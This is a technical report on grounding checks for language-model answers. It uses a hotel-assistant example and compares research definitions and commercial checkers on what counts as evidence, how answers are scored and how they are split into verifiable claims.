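# Grounding checks: testing whether a model's answer is supported by its context, in one turn and across a conversation

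## What a grounding check asks

A grounding check decides whether the material a language model had when it wrote an answer supports that answer. The checker can be a trained person, a small classifier, or a second language model with a suitable prompt. Each is given some evidence D and a claim c, and decides whether D supports c.

A model trained on public text has no access to a particular hotel's cancellation rules or a law firm's files, and its information stops at the date of its training data. Developers therefore fetch the relevant documents and put them in the prompt, which creates the need for grounding checks. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) gave this method its name, usually shortened to RAG. In the paper's system, a retriever searched 21 million hundred-word Wikipedia passages for the few that best matched a question,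 and a second model wrote the answer given the question and those passages.

A model may not use the right document even when it is in the prompt. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of questions about places, describes two ways a model can fail. It may override the supplied facts with what it learned in training, or it may accept a false statement in the context or the question.

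In research on conversation, "grounding" also means the work two speakers do to establish that they understand each other. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies that kind of grounding, but this report uses the word differently.

### A hotel assistant

For example, a hotel might use an assistant to answer guests' questions. Its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user message) contains three facts: today is 4 May 2026, check-in is at 15:00, and late check-out costs €20 for members and €35 for others. The software has also fetched a document with the rule that cancellation is free until 48 hours before check-in. A guest writes, "I'm a member, arriving Friday 8 May. Can I cancel free?" The model replies, "Yes, until 15:00 on Wednesday 6 May. Breakfast is included."

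The reply makes two claims. The first, that this guest can cancel free of charge until 15:00 on Wednesday 6 May, is grounded. The evidence doesn't state that deadline but implies it. The guest arrives on Friday 8 May and check-in is at 15:00, so 48 hours earlier is 15:00 on Wednesday. Today is 4 May, so the deadline hasn't passed and "yes" is the right answer. This claim doesn't depend on the guest's membership or the late check-out prices, though both matter for the guest's next question.

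The second claim, that breakfast is included, is ungrounded. Breakfast doesn't appear in the system prompt, the document or the guest's message. Nothing there rules it out, and plenty of hotels do include breakfast, but that doesn't show that this one does.

### What counts as support

Researchers usually define "support" as textual entailment. A text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically conclude that the statement is most likely true. This is a looser standard than logical proof, and entailment may not hold in reverse. The hotel's 48-hour rule entails that a guest can cancel for free a week ahead, but a reader couldn't infer the 48-hour rule from that fact alone.

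*MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small, cheap checkers, writes the task as a function M(D, c) that returns 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it does not. (A detector would naturally use the reverse convention, since it looks for ungrounded claims.) Where there are several documents, *MiniCheck* passes a claim if at least one of them supports it alone. The hotel deadline would fail under that rule if the system prompt and the cancellation document were checked separately, because neither contains both the check-in time and the 48 hours. A hotel assistant therefore needs the texts joined into a single D, an option that *MiniCheck* mentions but did not need for the datasets it covers.

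Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a more intuitive test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree with it once "According to P" is added in front, where P is the source. Their main example is similar to the hotel deadline. The source gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his first solo album in November 1968. The statement is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The source doesn't give his age at the time, but it is still reasonable to say "according to this source, Harrison was 25". The claim about breakfast fails the test because it is not reasonable to say "according to the hotel's information, breakfast is included".

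It is less clear how much inference a grounding check should allow. In a harder case from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists the running times of three films, and the statement gives 558 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The times add up to 558, but a reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

Existing checkers differ on this. The prompt in *RankJudge* (2026), a system for testing judges on conversations, allows reasonable inferences that combine several statements. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), which deals with what an assistant may conclude about its user, allows an inference only from converging evidence or an explicit entry in the user's profile. It rules out any claim that is "merely plausible or thematically consistent", a description that fits the breakfast example.

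Amazon Web Services describes two versions of its grounding filter in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. The stricter version lowers the score for any information the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, so the hotel's correct deadline could lose points. Two checkers can therefore disagree about the same claim while both work as designed, and it seems wise to write down each checker's rule on inference before comparing them.

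### Why there are usually two labels

Entailment datasets normally have three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) describes the standard method, in which a crowd worker reads a sentence and writes one new sentence that it entails, one that it contradicts, and one on which it is neutral. Grounding checks mostly merge contradiction and neutral. "Breakfast is included" is neutral with respect to the hotel's evidence, and "You can cancel free until Thursday evening" would contradict it, but both count as ungrounded.

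*TRUE* (2022) converted 11 human-labelled datasets to a common format and explicitly merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into one label, "inconsistent". Its reasons were largely practical. Most of the existing datasets had no finer error labels, a binary label made different tasks comparable, and a filter has to make a binary decision anyway. *TRUE* also argued that models were at too early a stage for finer labels to be worthwhile, but that argument is weaker now. *MiniCheck* dropped the contradiction class because contradictions were rare in its benchmark.

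A binary label doesn't show how serious an error is. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) criticizes FactCC, an older binary checker, for being unable to tell a mildly paraphrased sentence from a completely fabricated one. The example is odd, since a faithful paraphrase should pass, but the criticism has some merit. A deadline that is wrong by one hour gets the same label as an invented promise of a full refund at any time.

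Some evaluations keep more detail for this reason. *MedRiskEval* (2025), a medical benchmark, sorts each sentence of an answer into supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needed. The extra labels help a developer find the fault. A contradiction suggests that the model misread the document, while an unsupported addition suggests that it filled a gap with information from training. A developer can later merge the labels into two, which are enough to decide whether to pass or flag a claim, but can't recover the original labels from those two.

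Grounding checks are often similarly strict about the answer as a whole. In the grounding part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of benchmarks for factual accuracy, a single ungrounded claim makes the entire response "not accurate". The hotel reply fails under that rule, even though it gives the correct deadline.

### Grounded and true are different things

Suppose the hotel does in fact give every guest breakfast. The second claim is then true, and it is still ungrounded.

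Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found a correct but unsupported claim in a model's summary of a BBC article. The article described the choice of a candidate for London mayor without giving the year of the election. The model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, as did the summary written by the BBC's journalist. But over 90% of the material that models added from outside the articles was wrong.

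Question answering shows the same mismatch on a larger scale. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the right answer. In the tests for *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant that searches the literature, models given no documents answered between 34% and 41% of questions correctly. The two sets of questions differ, so the figures are not a trend, but they show that a correct answer is poor evidence that the model used its documents. *MuninAI* also reports two models that were almost equally accurate when they ran their own searches (86.9% and 87.4%), but the share of their claims supported by the retrieved passages differed by nearly nine percentage points.

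Conversely, an answer can be grounded but false if the document is wrong. Suppose the hotel moved to a 72-hour rule last week and nobody updated the file. The real deadline is now 15:00 on Tuesday 5 May. The model's answer of Wednesday is still grounded in the file, but a guest who relies on it may have to pay.

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023) created this situation on purpose. Their annotators rewrote well-known facts in Wikipedia passages to conflict with what models had learned in training. A model that repeats the altered fact has used the passage, while one that gives the original fact has answered from memory. Grounding scores were 4.7 points lower on average with the altered passages than with the originals, which Lee and colleagues tentatively attributed to the conflict with the model's stored knowledge.

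Commercial tools have the same weakness. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the documentation for a checker that can also correct answers, gives an example in which a customer asks for the current interest rate. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", the model answers 5%, and the tool changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%". The correction matches the source's number but drops the date, so a customer who asks two years later may well get a stale figure. Microsoft advises its customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, which the check cannot do for them.

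*TRUE* justifies this narrow definition by arguing that judging whether a claim is true in the world depends on the judge's knowledge and values, while judging whether a given text supports it is better defined. Rashkin and colleagues similarly leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation.

Maynez and colleagues hold that a summary may draw on outside knowledge if the added background facts are correct and improve it, as a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game. That seems reasonable for a sports report, but much less so for the hotel example, where the model has no source on breakfast and would be guessing even if its answer were right.

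### A stricter definition

An answer can also go wrong by leaving something out. A bare "Yes" to the guest's question would be grounded, since the guest can cancel for free on 4 May, but it would be a bad answer because a guest who then waited until Thursday would miss the deadline.

Lee and colleagues define a truly grounded answer as one that uses all the necessary knowledge in the context and adds nothing from outside it. In their example, a company asks a model about job applicants and supplies each applicant's résumé. One response makes a candidate look weaker than the résumé does by omitting a key detail, while another makes the candidate look stronger by adding something from the model's memory. Only a third response, which includes everything relevant from the résumé and nothing else, meets the definition.

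To score this, they split texts into short single facts. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's facts that the context contains, recall (R) is the share of the necessary facts that the answer contains, and the grounding score is 2PR / (P + R). If the deadline is the only necessary fact in the hotel case, the model's reply has a recall of 1 because it includes the deadline, and a precision of 1/2 because the context supports one of its two claims. Its grounding score is therefore 2/3. The bare "Yes" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0, so it scores 0. Across the 25 models that Lee and colleagues tested, a high rate of correct answers did not guarantee a high grounding score.

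Other designs judge completeness separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* first checks support and then disqualifies responses that dodge the request, because a model could otherwise score well by being short and vague. In one of its examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the model answers that the company "faced challenges". AWS gives relevance its own score. The answer "The capital of UK is London" can be grounded and still be useless to someone who asked about Japan.

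Measuring invention and omission separately seems better for most purposes. If "ungrounded" covers both, a developer can't tell from a flag which one happened. In the ordinary sense, "grounded" means only that the evidence supports the claim.

### Who uses these checks

The most direct use of a grounding check is as a live filter between the model and the reader. AWS lets a customer block a low-scoring response or only record the result, and Microsoft lists customer-support chatbots among the uses of its tool. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) explains that in legal research, a flag may prompt a manual check or a new attempt at the answer. Grounded and ungrounded answers can be nearly identical. In the paper's example, two answers on the duty to preserve documents differ only at the end, where the duty lapses once a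 party no longer reasonably anticipates litigation in the grounded answer, and when the party files a motion to dismiss in the ungrounded one.

Developers and buyers also use grounding checks to compare models. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) tests models on everyday consumer tasks. Pass rates on its grounding checks for shopping and gaming ranged from 38.0% for Gemini 3 Pro to 70.8% for GPT 5.1. These rates cover only responses that had already met the index's main criteria.

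An operator can also run a checker over stored conversations to estimate how often a deployed assistant makes unsupported claims. This doesn't require blocking any answers, but the checker's mistakes carry over into the estimate and into any ranking of models that uses the checker. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a checker by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ungrounded items it flags and the share of grounded items it passes.

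## Deciding what counts as evidence

For the hotel assistant, everything in the prompt counted as evidence: the system prompt, the cancellation document and the guest's message. Real checkers often use less, which can change how they label even an ordinary answer. An assistant that calls tools also has their results in its context. In a longer conversation, the context includes the assistant's earlier answers too, which are weak evidence because the model may have invented them.

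### Facts and instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt usually mixes facts with instructions. The hotel's system prompt includes the check-in time, which the cancellation deadline depends on, so a checker that doesn't receive the prompt can't confirm the deadline. *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), counts the developer's instructions as evidence. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a check that compares answers only with a store of uploaded documents. A hotel using this check would also need to put its check-in time in one of those documents.

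It seems right to count facts the operator put in the context as evidence, since they are there for the model to use. The main risk, as with any source, is that they go out of date, for example if the software fails to update a line such as "today is 4 May".

It is harder to decide what an instruction supports. A checker can count whatever the instruction states or takes for granted, but not claims that would merely help to carry it out. "Offer members late check-out for €20" supports the price, because the instruction makes no sense otherwise. "Encourage guests to book directly" doesn't support the claim that booking directly is cheapest, even though a model that makes the claim is arguably doing what the operator wanted. Instructions also support statements about the assistant itself, so "I can't change your booking here" is grounded if the operator has forbidden the assistant to change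 bookings.

A grounding check can't protect guests from an operator who exaggerates. If the operator writes "Tell guests our restaurant is the best in town", the boast passes the "According to P" test, because the hotel does assert it.

### Retrieved documents

The natural rule for documents is to count as evidence every passage that was in the prompt when the model wrote its answer, and nothing else. OpenAI's check instead runs a new search of the document store, so it can pass a claim because of a document that wasn't in the prompt, or flag a supported claim because the search missed the right page. OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements about three companies' financial filings, measuring the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With the default model, the score fell from 0.914 for a 1 MB store to 0.802 for a 105 MB one. OpenAI suggests that irrelevant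 documents in the larger stores partly explain the drop, though GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the largest store than on the smallest.

The wider search can make sense for a guest, who mainly wants to know whether the hotel's files support the answer and may not care which file the model read. But a developer who wants to find out whether the model sticks to its documents needs to check the answer against the passages it actually had.

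A passage's title, author and date should count as evidence along with its text. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* lets developers attach these attributes to each passage. If the passage is "Toronto is the capital of Ontario" and its author attribute is Wikipedia, then "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" is grounded, while the same claim credited to the Government of Ontario is less grounded. In a hotel chain's documents, the title may be the only sign that a cancellation rule belongs to a different hotel.

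An answer can repeat a number from the source and still be ungrounded if it misstates what the number refers to. In an example from AWS, the source gives 23.99% as the charge for paying a credit card bill late, but the answer gives it as the card's transaction charge.

### Tool results

Tool results are often the best evidence available, since they can be specific to one customer and minutes old. The checker should get the tool's full output. The model's request to the tool is not evidence, because the model wrote it. If the model searches for "rooms with free breakfast", the search terms don't show that any such room exists.

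A failed lookup supports only the claim that the lookup failed. *Hallucination*, Arize's documentation for an evaluator in its Phoenix software, lists uses for the evaluator that include catching answers that assert data a tool never returned or returned an error for. Results also go out of date. "There is one room left" may be grounded in a search from ten minutes ago but no longer be true, so "there was one room left when I checked" is the safer claim.

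The practical problem is getting tool results to the checker. According to Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, its groundedness evaluator can extract the evidence from tool results when the developer supplies no separate context. But Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* advises against using the groundedness evaluator on conversations that call certain tools with limited support, including the search tools Azure AI Search and Bing Grounding. Many assistants get most of their evidence from search.

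### What the user says

Suppose the hotel's reply had added, "Late check-out will cost you €20." That price is for members, and the only evidence that this guest is a member is the guest's own message. Flagging the claim would still be odd, because people are usually the best source on their own plans, preferences and circumstances, and an assistant that ignored what they said about these would not be much use.

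A guest's messages are a much worse source on the hotel. If the guest writes, "A friend told me breakfast is free here, so when is it served?", the message supports the claim that a friend said breakfast is free, but not the claim that it is free. Arize treats user messages in general as authoritative, along with tool results and retrieved text. Taken literally, that rule would let the friend's remark support the claim that breakfast is free.

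A sensible compromise is to accept what users say about themselves unless a record contradicts it, and to treat what they say about the world only as evidence that they said it. Guests can lie about membership to get a discount, but that matters less for a chat answer than for the bill, and the software that charges them should look up the account anyway.

### Arithmetic and dates

*Paladin-mini* (Ivry and Nahum, 2025), a paper on a small grounding checker, gives an example from a toy shop. LEGO sets cost $80, remote control cars cost $120, and buying three or more items gets a 15% discount. The answer under test is that two LEGO sets and one car cost $238 after the discount. This is correct, since the full price is 2 × $80 + $120 = $280 and the discount is $42, but the MiniCheck checker labelled the answer ungrounded.

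The $238 example fits a typical reader's standard of grounding better than it fits Ivry and Nahum's own formal definition. A typical reader would call the claim grounded because the evidence gives both prices and the discount, and $238 follows by arithmetic. The formal definition is stricter and requires the claim to be true in every interpretation in which the evidence is true. The discount might apply only to three of the same item, which would make the price $280, or the shop might add tax at the till. Few customers would read the offer in either of these ways, but the evidence doesn't rule them out.

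It seems best to count a derived figure as grounded if every input is in the evidence, an ordinary reader would do the same calculation, and the result is correct. $248 would be ungrounded, and so would a prediction that the shop will offer 20% at Christmas. One argument against allowing derived figures is that some checkers can't do the sums, so they flag correct answers. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing AI agents, lists reasonable inferences marked as unfaithful as a common problem with its evaluator, and tells developers to consider whether they expect the agent to make inferences. Developers can also have a program redo the arithmetic. Banning derived figures would make checking easier, but the assistant could then no longer tell a customer what three toys cost.

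Dates work the same way, but the checker needs the date of the conversation. The hotel's "yes" is correct because the guest asked on 4 May. If the operator checks stored conversations in June without supplying their dates, the checker may treat the deadline as already passed.

### Common knowledge

None of the hotel's documents state that 6 May 2026 is a Wednesday or that a day has 24 hours, and a checker that required a source for such facts would flag almost everything. But if the checker accepts anything widely known, the model can go back to answering from memory.

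Arize's *Hallucination* evaluator allows ordinary general knowledge that doesn't contradict the conversation, but flags unsupported facts specific to the situation. Its *Faithfulness* evaluator marks an answer as unfaithful if it contains information that is absent from the supplied text. If an assistant at a Paris hotel mentions that the Louvre is a museum, *Hallucination* would allow the remark, but *Faithfulness* could fail it. *Hallucination* would still require evidence for a claim that the hotel sells tickets to the Louvre.

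The first rule suits a chatbot better, but it requires the checker to decide what is generally known. The label then depends partly on the checker's own knowledge, which *TRUE* was designed to avoid. For legal or medical answers, where an inaccurately recalled fact can do real damage, the stricter rule may be worth the extra flags.

### Hedges, refusals and small talk

A hedged claim should need some support of its own, even though in one sense nothing can refute it. Otherwise, a model could pass every check by adding "may". For example, a document that includes breakfast with certain rates would support "Breakfast may be included". "Hotels often include breakfast, but I have no information about this one" is fine if the rule allows common knowledge.

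The last part of that sentence is a claim about the context that a checker can test. If the hotel's document does cover breakfast, "I have no information about breakfast" is ungrounded. A checker that passes every refusal automatically can miss cases in which the model overlooked the answer. A bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" makes no claim about the context, so the checker has nothing to test.

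Small talk also needs no evidence, but developers still have to decide how to count it. Google's check uses a separate marker for sentences that need no grounding, such as "Here is what I found". OpenAI's doesn't flag opinions or questions. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a setting that lets developers choose when to run the check, for example on an important question but not on chitchat. AWS's stricter version lowers the score for conversational phrasing, which seems a poor fit for a polite assistant.

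ADK labels such sentences "not applicable" and scores a reply by the share of its sentences that are either supported or not applicable. A reply with four pleasantries and one invented fact would therefore score 0.8, just enough to meet the threshold in ADK's sample configuration. If the pleasantries were not counted, the same reply would score zero.

### When two sources conflict

Suppose the search returns two files, one with the hotel's old 48-hour rule and one with its new 72-hour rule. The deadline is Wednesday under the old rule and Tuesday under the new one. In *MiniCheck*, a claim passes if any single document supports it, so both deadlines are grounded. Google requires support from "one or more of the given facts", which appears to have the same effect.

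A better approach is to rank the sources in advance. A newer document could override an older one, and a record of this guest's booking could override a general page. If the guest claims to be a member but the account lookup finds no membership, the record should take priority. Newer isn't always better, though, since a guest who booked under the 48-hour rule may still be entitled to it.

If the ranking doesn't settle which deadline applies, an answer that picks one without comment should count as ungrounded. An answer that mentions both rules and sends the guest to reception is grounded in both files. ADK's "disputed" label would suit the answer that picks one deadline, and disputed sentences don't count towards ADK's score. If the prompt contains neither file's date, the model can't determine which is newer, and the developer should fix the prompt before attributing the error to the model.

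### How current products define the inputs

The main commercial and open-source checkers differ in what they accept as evidence, and their documentation makes most of the differences fairly clear.

| Checker | What the developer supplies | What can support a claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Answer and a list of "facts" | The facts and their attributes | Score from 0 to 1, with citations for each claim |
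| AWS | Source, query and response | The source | Separate scores for grounding and relevance |
| Microsoft, groundedness detection | Answer, sources and, for question answering, the query | The sources | Grounded or ungrounded, with an optional correction |
| Arize, Faithfulness | Query, answer and retrieved text | The retrieved text | Faithful or unfaithful |
| Arize, Hallucination | Labelled transcript and latest answer | User messages, tool results and retrieved text | Grounded or hallucinated |
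| ADK | Agent's response and its context | Instructions, user prompt, tool definitions and tool results | Share of sentences that pass |
| OpenAI | Answer and a document store | Documents found in the store | Flag with a confidence score |

Google treats each sentence as one claim and requires the evidence to support all of it. In its example, "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975", the founders are right but the year is wrong, so the whole sentence is ungrounded. The request has no field for the user's question, so for the hotel's answer, "Yes, until 15:00 on Wednesday 6 May", the checker would have to work out from the answer alone what the guest may do until then.

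AWS has a field for the question but defines grounding as support from the source. A guest's membership or arrival date that appears only in the question may not count as support, so it is safer to copy it into the source. AWS combines multiple sources before it checks the response, which helps with the hotel deadline because the deadline depends on two texts. The limits are 100,000 characters for the source, 1,000 for the question and 5,000 for the response.

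Microsoft's detector accepts up to 55,000 characters of sources and 7,500 for the answer and query, according to *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. The query must have at least three words, so a guest's "And breakfast?" is too short. The developer also chooses between a medical and a general setting, and between summarisation and question answering. These choices adjust the detector's sensitivity, so two hospitals that choose different settings could get different labels for the same answer.

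Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* describes two more definitions, each used by a different evaluator. Groundedness gives a score from 1 to 5 and by default passes anything from 3 up. Groundedness Pro returns "true" only if all of the content is grounded. The hotel reply, with one supported claim and one invented one, could pass Groundedness but should fail Groundedness Pro. Developers can also rewrite the Groundedness prompt, so two companies that both report "Groundedness" may not be measuring the same thing.

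Arize's *Faithfulness* evaluator is meant for an answer based on one block of retrieved text, though the developer can join several documents into that block. *Hallucination* is for whole conversations and needs a role label on every turn to distinguish a tool result from something the assistant said earlier. An older Arize evaluator also used the word "hallucinated" but checked the answer against a single reference text, so a team's hallucination rate could change when it upgrades, even if its assistant hasn't changed.

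### Writing the rule down

These differences change the hotel reply's score. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, from a testing package for the Elixir programming language, sorts claims into those the context supports, those it contradicts and those it doesn't mention, and counts the unmentioned claims as faithful. The hotel's evidence doesn't mention breakfast, so the reply scores 2 out of 2. A checker that requires support for every claim, but allows the date calculation, gives it 1 out of 2. One that also forbids inferences gives it 0.

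Those scores range from perfect to worthless, though none of them is a mistake. A report that an assistant is "95% grounded" therefore means very little to a reader who doesn't know the scoring rule.

Test labels should follow the same rules as the checker. If the labellers accept figures derived from the context, such as totals, and the checker doesn't, every correct total it flags will be counted as a false alarm, and a developer may spend weeks trying to improve a checker that was following a different rule. Before anyone labels anything, the team should settle what counts as evidence, how to treat borderline cases and which source takes precedence when two conflict. It should then give the same written rules to the labellers and, if the checker takes a prompt, to the checker.

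### A judge with the policy document

One experiment gives some reason for caution about giving the checker every document that could matter. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. A policy document sets out which changes the agent may make. Im ran 2,160 conversations and compared several automatic ways to judge them.

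Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing data. They didn't see the automatic verdicts or the benchmark's answer key.

The strongest judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, read each transcript and returned a pass or a fail. Without the policy document, it failed 34 of the 53 conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, and 11 of the 55 that were correct in every respect. With the policy document, it failed 51 of the 53 incorrect conversations, but also 40 of the 55 correct ones. Its balanced accuracy on these two groups was about 72% without the policy and 62% with it.

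Im mainly measured the share of the judge's verdicts that matched the human labels, weighted so that the sample represented all 2,160 conversations. On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, this agreement fell from 0.737 to 0.580 when the judge was given the policy. A judge that passed every conversation would have scored 0.568. Agreement hardly changed for a weaker judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

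These judges assessed task success, not grounding. An agent that cancels a booking against the rules and then truthfully reports the cancellation has failed its task, but its report is grounded. The figures therefore can't be used as error rates for a grounding checker, but they are a reason to test a checker both with and without a long policy document before relying on either version.

Im didn't establish why the judge became so strict. It may have been applying a different rule from the human labellers, who had agreed to judge compliance by how things stood at the end and to ignore missteps that the agent corrected along the way. A judge that required every turn to comply with the policy would fail many conversations that the labellers passed. The labellers had needed a meeting to settle on their rule. Their agreement on compliance then rose from 65% to 74%, but it was still modest after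 allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.306, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Im also found a problem with too little evidence, in a part of the study closer to a grounding check. Before the agent changed a record, a second model checked whether the conversation justified the change, but it received only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one case, the shop's order lookup returned 1,304 characters, and the order's status came at character 950, so the checker did not receive it. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the ground that nothing in the conversation confirmed the status, and the software then blocked the change. About 59% of the shop's tool results were longer than 800 characters.

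## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

The hotel reply divides easily into a claim about the deadline and a claim about breakfast. Longer answers can contain dozens of claims, with several in one sentence. A developer has to decide how finely to divide an answer and how to combine the verdicts on its claims into one. Fragments such as "Yes, until 15:00" also need rewriting before they can be checked on their own.

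### Whole answers, sentences and atomic facts

A checker can give one verdict on the whole answer, one on each sentence, or one on each atomic fact, a short statement of a single piece of information. A whole-answer verdict takes the least computation, but it doesn't show where the fault is and may miss more faults. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that correct text obscures an isolated error. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes the same effect within a single compound claim, which a checker may pass if the evidence strongly supports two of its three parts but contradicts the third.

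Splitting an answer into claims seems to have a real but fairly small effect with strong judges. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had four models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, compare answers with a reference text, once as a whole and once by listing the claims and checking each. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, listing the claims was more accurate for all four judges, by 0.5 to 3.25 points, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. When the fault was an omission, judging the answer as a whole was more accurate, by up to 15.5 points, because a list of an answer's claims doesn't include what the answer left out. Omissions matter less here, since a grounding check in the ordinary sense doesn't test completeness.

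Sentences are a convenient unit between the whole answer and the single claim because simple software can find them. But a sentence gets only one label, even if it makes two claims. If "You can cancel free until Wednesday and breakfast is included" is marked unsupported, a developer can't tell which half failed.

Splitting an answer into atomic facts shows which parts are unsupported, but it requires many more checks. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 atomic facts each. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 separate checks. Checking by hand is even slower. In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two annotators spent around ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, partly because they had to read the academic papers first.

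Checking all the claims in one call can reduce this cost when they share the same evidence. In a test on summaries of interviews and council meetings, *MiniCheck* had GPT-4 label every sentence of a summary in one call. This was about as accurate as making a separate call for each sentence, and cost $6.72 instead of $16.70.

It is also unclear where splitting should stop. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits naturally into one claim per state. Those claims could be split again, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims. One sensible rule, from a prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), is to split a conjunction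 only when its parts could receive different labels.

Some answers aren't suited to being split into claims. Fan and colleagues check legal, medical and research answers claim by claim, but they judge each coding answer as a whole, looking for invented packages and functions.

### From the hotel reply to a list of claims

Suppose the hotel assistant had begun its reply with "Happy to help!" The check would then produce the following list.

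| Text of the reply | Claim to check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Happy to help!" | None | None |
| "Yes, until 15:00 on Wednesday 6 May." | This guest can cancel free of charge until 15:00 on Wednesday 6 May 2026. | Grounded |
| "Breakfast is included." | This guest's booking includes breakfast. | Ungrounded |

The software splits the reply into three sentences and drops the greeting, which makes no claim. The second sentence can't be understood without the guest's question, so the extractor (usually a prompted language model) fills in who can do what. The checker then compares each claim with the evidence, and a rule combines the verdicts.

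It seems better to fill in a sentence's missing context before splitting it into claims. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared atomic facts produced in different ways with facts that people had written for the same sentences. The best match came from rewriting first and then splitting one sentence at a time. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, similarly selects the sentences that contain something verifiable and resolves their ambiguities before splitting them.

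The extractor may silently correct the answer, for example by changing "Wednesday 7 May" to "Wednesday 6 May", so that the checker passes a claim the assistant never made. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* avoids this by copying claims word for word. But a copied claim such as "Yes, until 15:00 on Wednesday 6 May" is still a fragment, so the checker would also need the guest's question.

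An extractor can also invent a claim. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a checker for biomedical answers, reports a manual review of 50 sets of extracted claims. In twelve sets, the extractor split one fact into redundant pieces; in eight, it left several facts joined together; and in three, it added a claim that the answer didn't make. In one case, an answer mentioned ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, and the extractor added that doctors prefer them to another type for diabetic patients. *MedRAGChecker* describes it as partly reassuring that its checker flags such inventions as unsupported, but the flag then counts against the answer even though the extractor made the mistake.

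Missed claims are harder to notice because they never reach the checker, so they can't fail the check. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors on answers from Microsoft Copilot and measured how much of the verifiable content the extracted claims covered. VeriScore, the most selective, covered 56.1%, while the other three covered between 87.4% and 92.2%. Claimify also discards a whole sentence if any ambiguity in it can't be resolved, even if the rest is clear. That may be reasonable for producing a clean list of facts to look up, but a grounding check should probably send such a sentence to a person.

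### Making a claim stand alone

Decontextualisation means rewriting a sentence so that a reader can understand it without the text around it. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) requires the new sentence to make sense with no context and to be true under the same conditions as the original sentence in its context. In the paper's example, a sentence from a Wikipedia article on Croatia at the World Cup describes reaching the 2018 final, which France won 4-2, as "their best result thus far". The rewrite replaces "their" with the Croatian national team's name and adds that the result was in the FIFA World Cup.

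The definition covers what a sentence states but not what it implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the same sentence implies "no", but a valid rewrite can omit that. A checker given only the rewrite may therefore never test the part of the answer the user relies on.

In Choi and colleagues' sample, about 30% of the sentences already stood alone, roughly 60% could be rewritten to do so, and about 10% depended too heavily on the surrounding text to be rewritten. Two of the researchers judged 67.5% of the best model's rewrites sufficient and correct, compared with 78.5% of the human annotators' rewrites. Models have become much better since 2021, but the human result suggests that the task is partly a matter of judgement, because readers differ in what they need to be told.

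A rewrite can add too much detail. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives an example in which "The album was released in 2018" became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the evidence gives the date but doesn't call the album a compilation, the checker flags a correct date because of a detail the extractor added from another sentence. Gunjal and Durrett found needless additions like this in 1.7% of claims with a cautious prompt and 9.6% with a looser one. Even at these low rates, a long answer can have several affected claims because it contains so many.

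Too little context is also a problem. A swimmer and a footballer are both called Dick Hanley, so a claim that gives only the name could be judged supported based on the wrong man's biography. On 726 claims about people who share a name, Gunjal and Durrett counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, relied on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% with bare atomic facts and between 73.4% and 76.2% with three methods of rewriting them.

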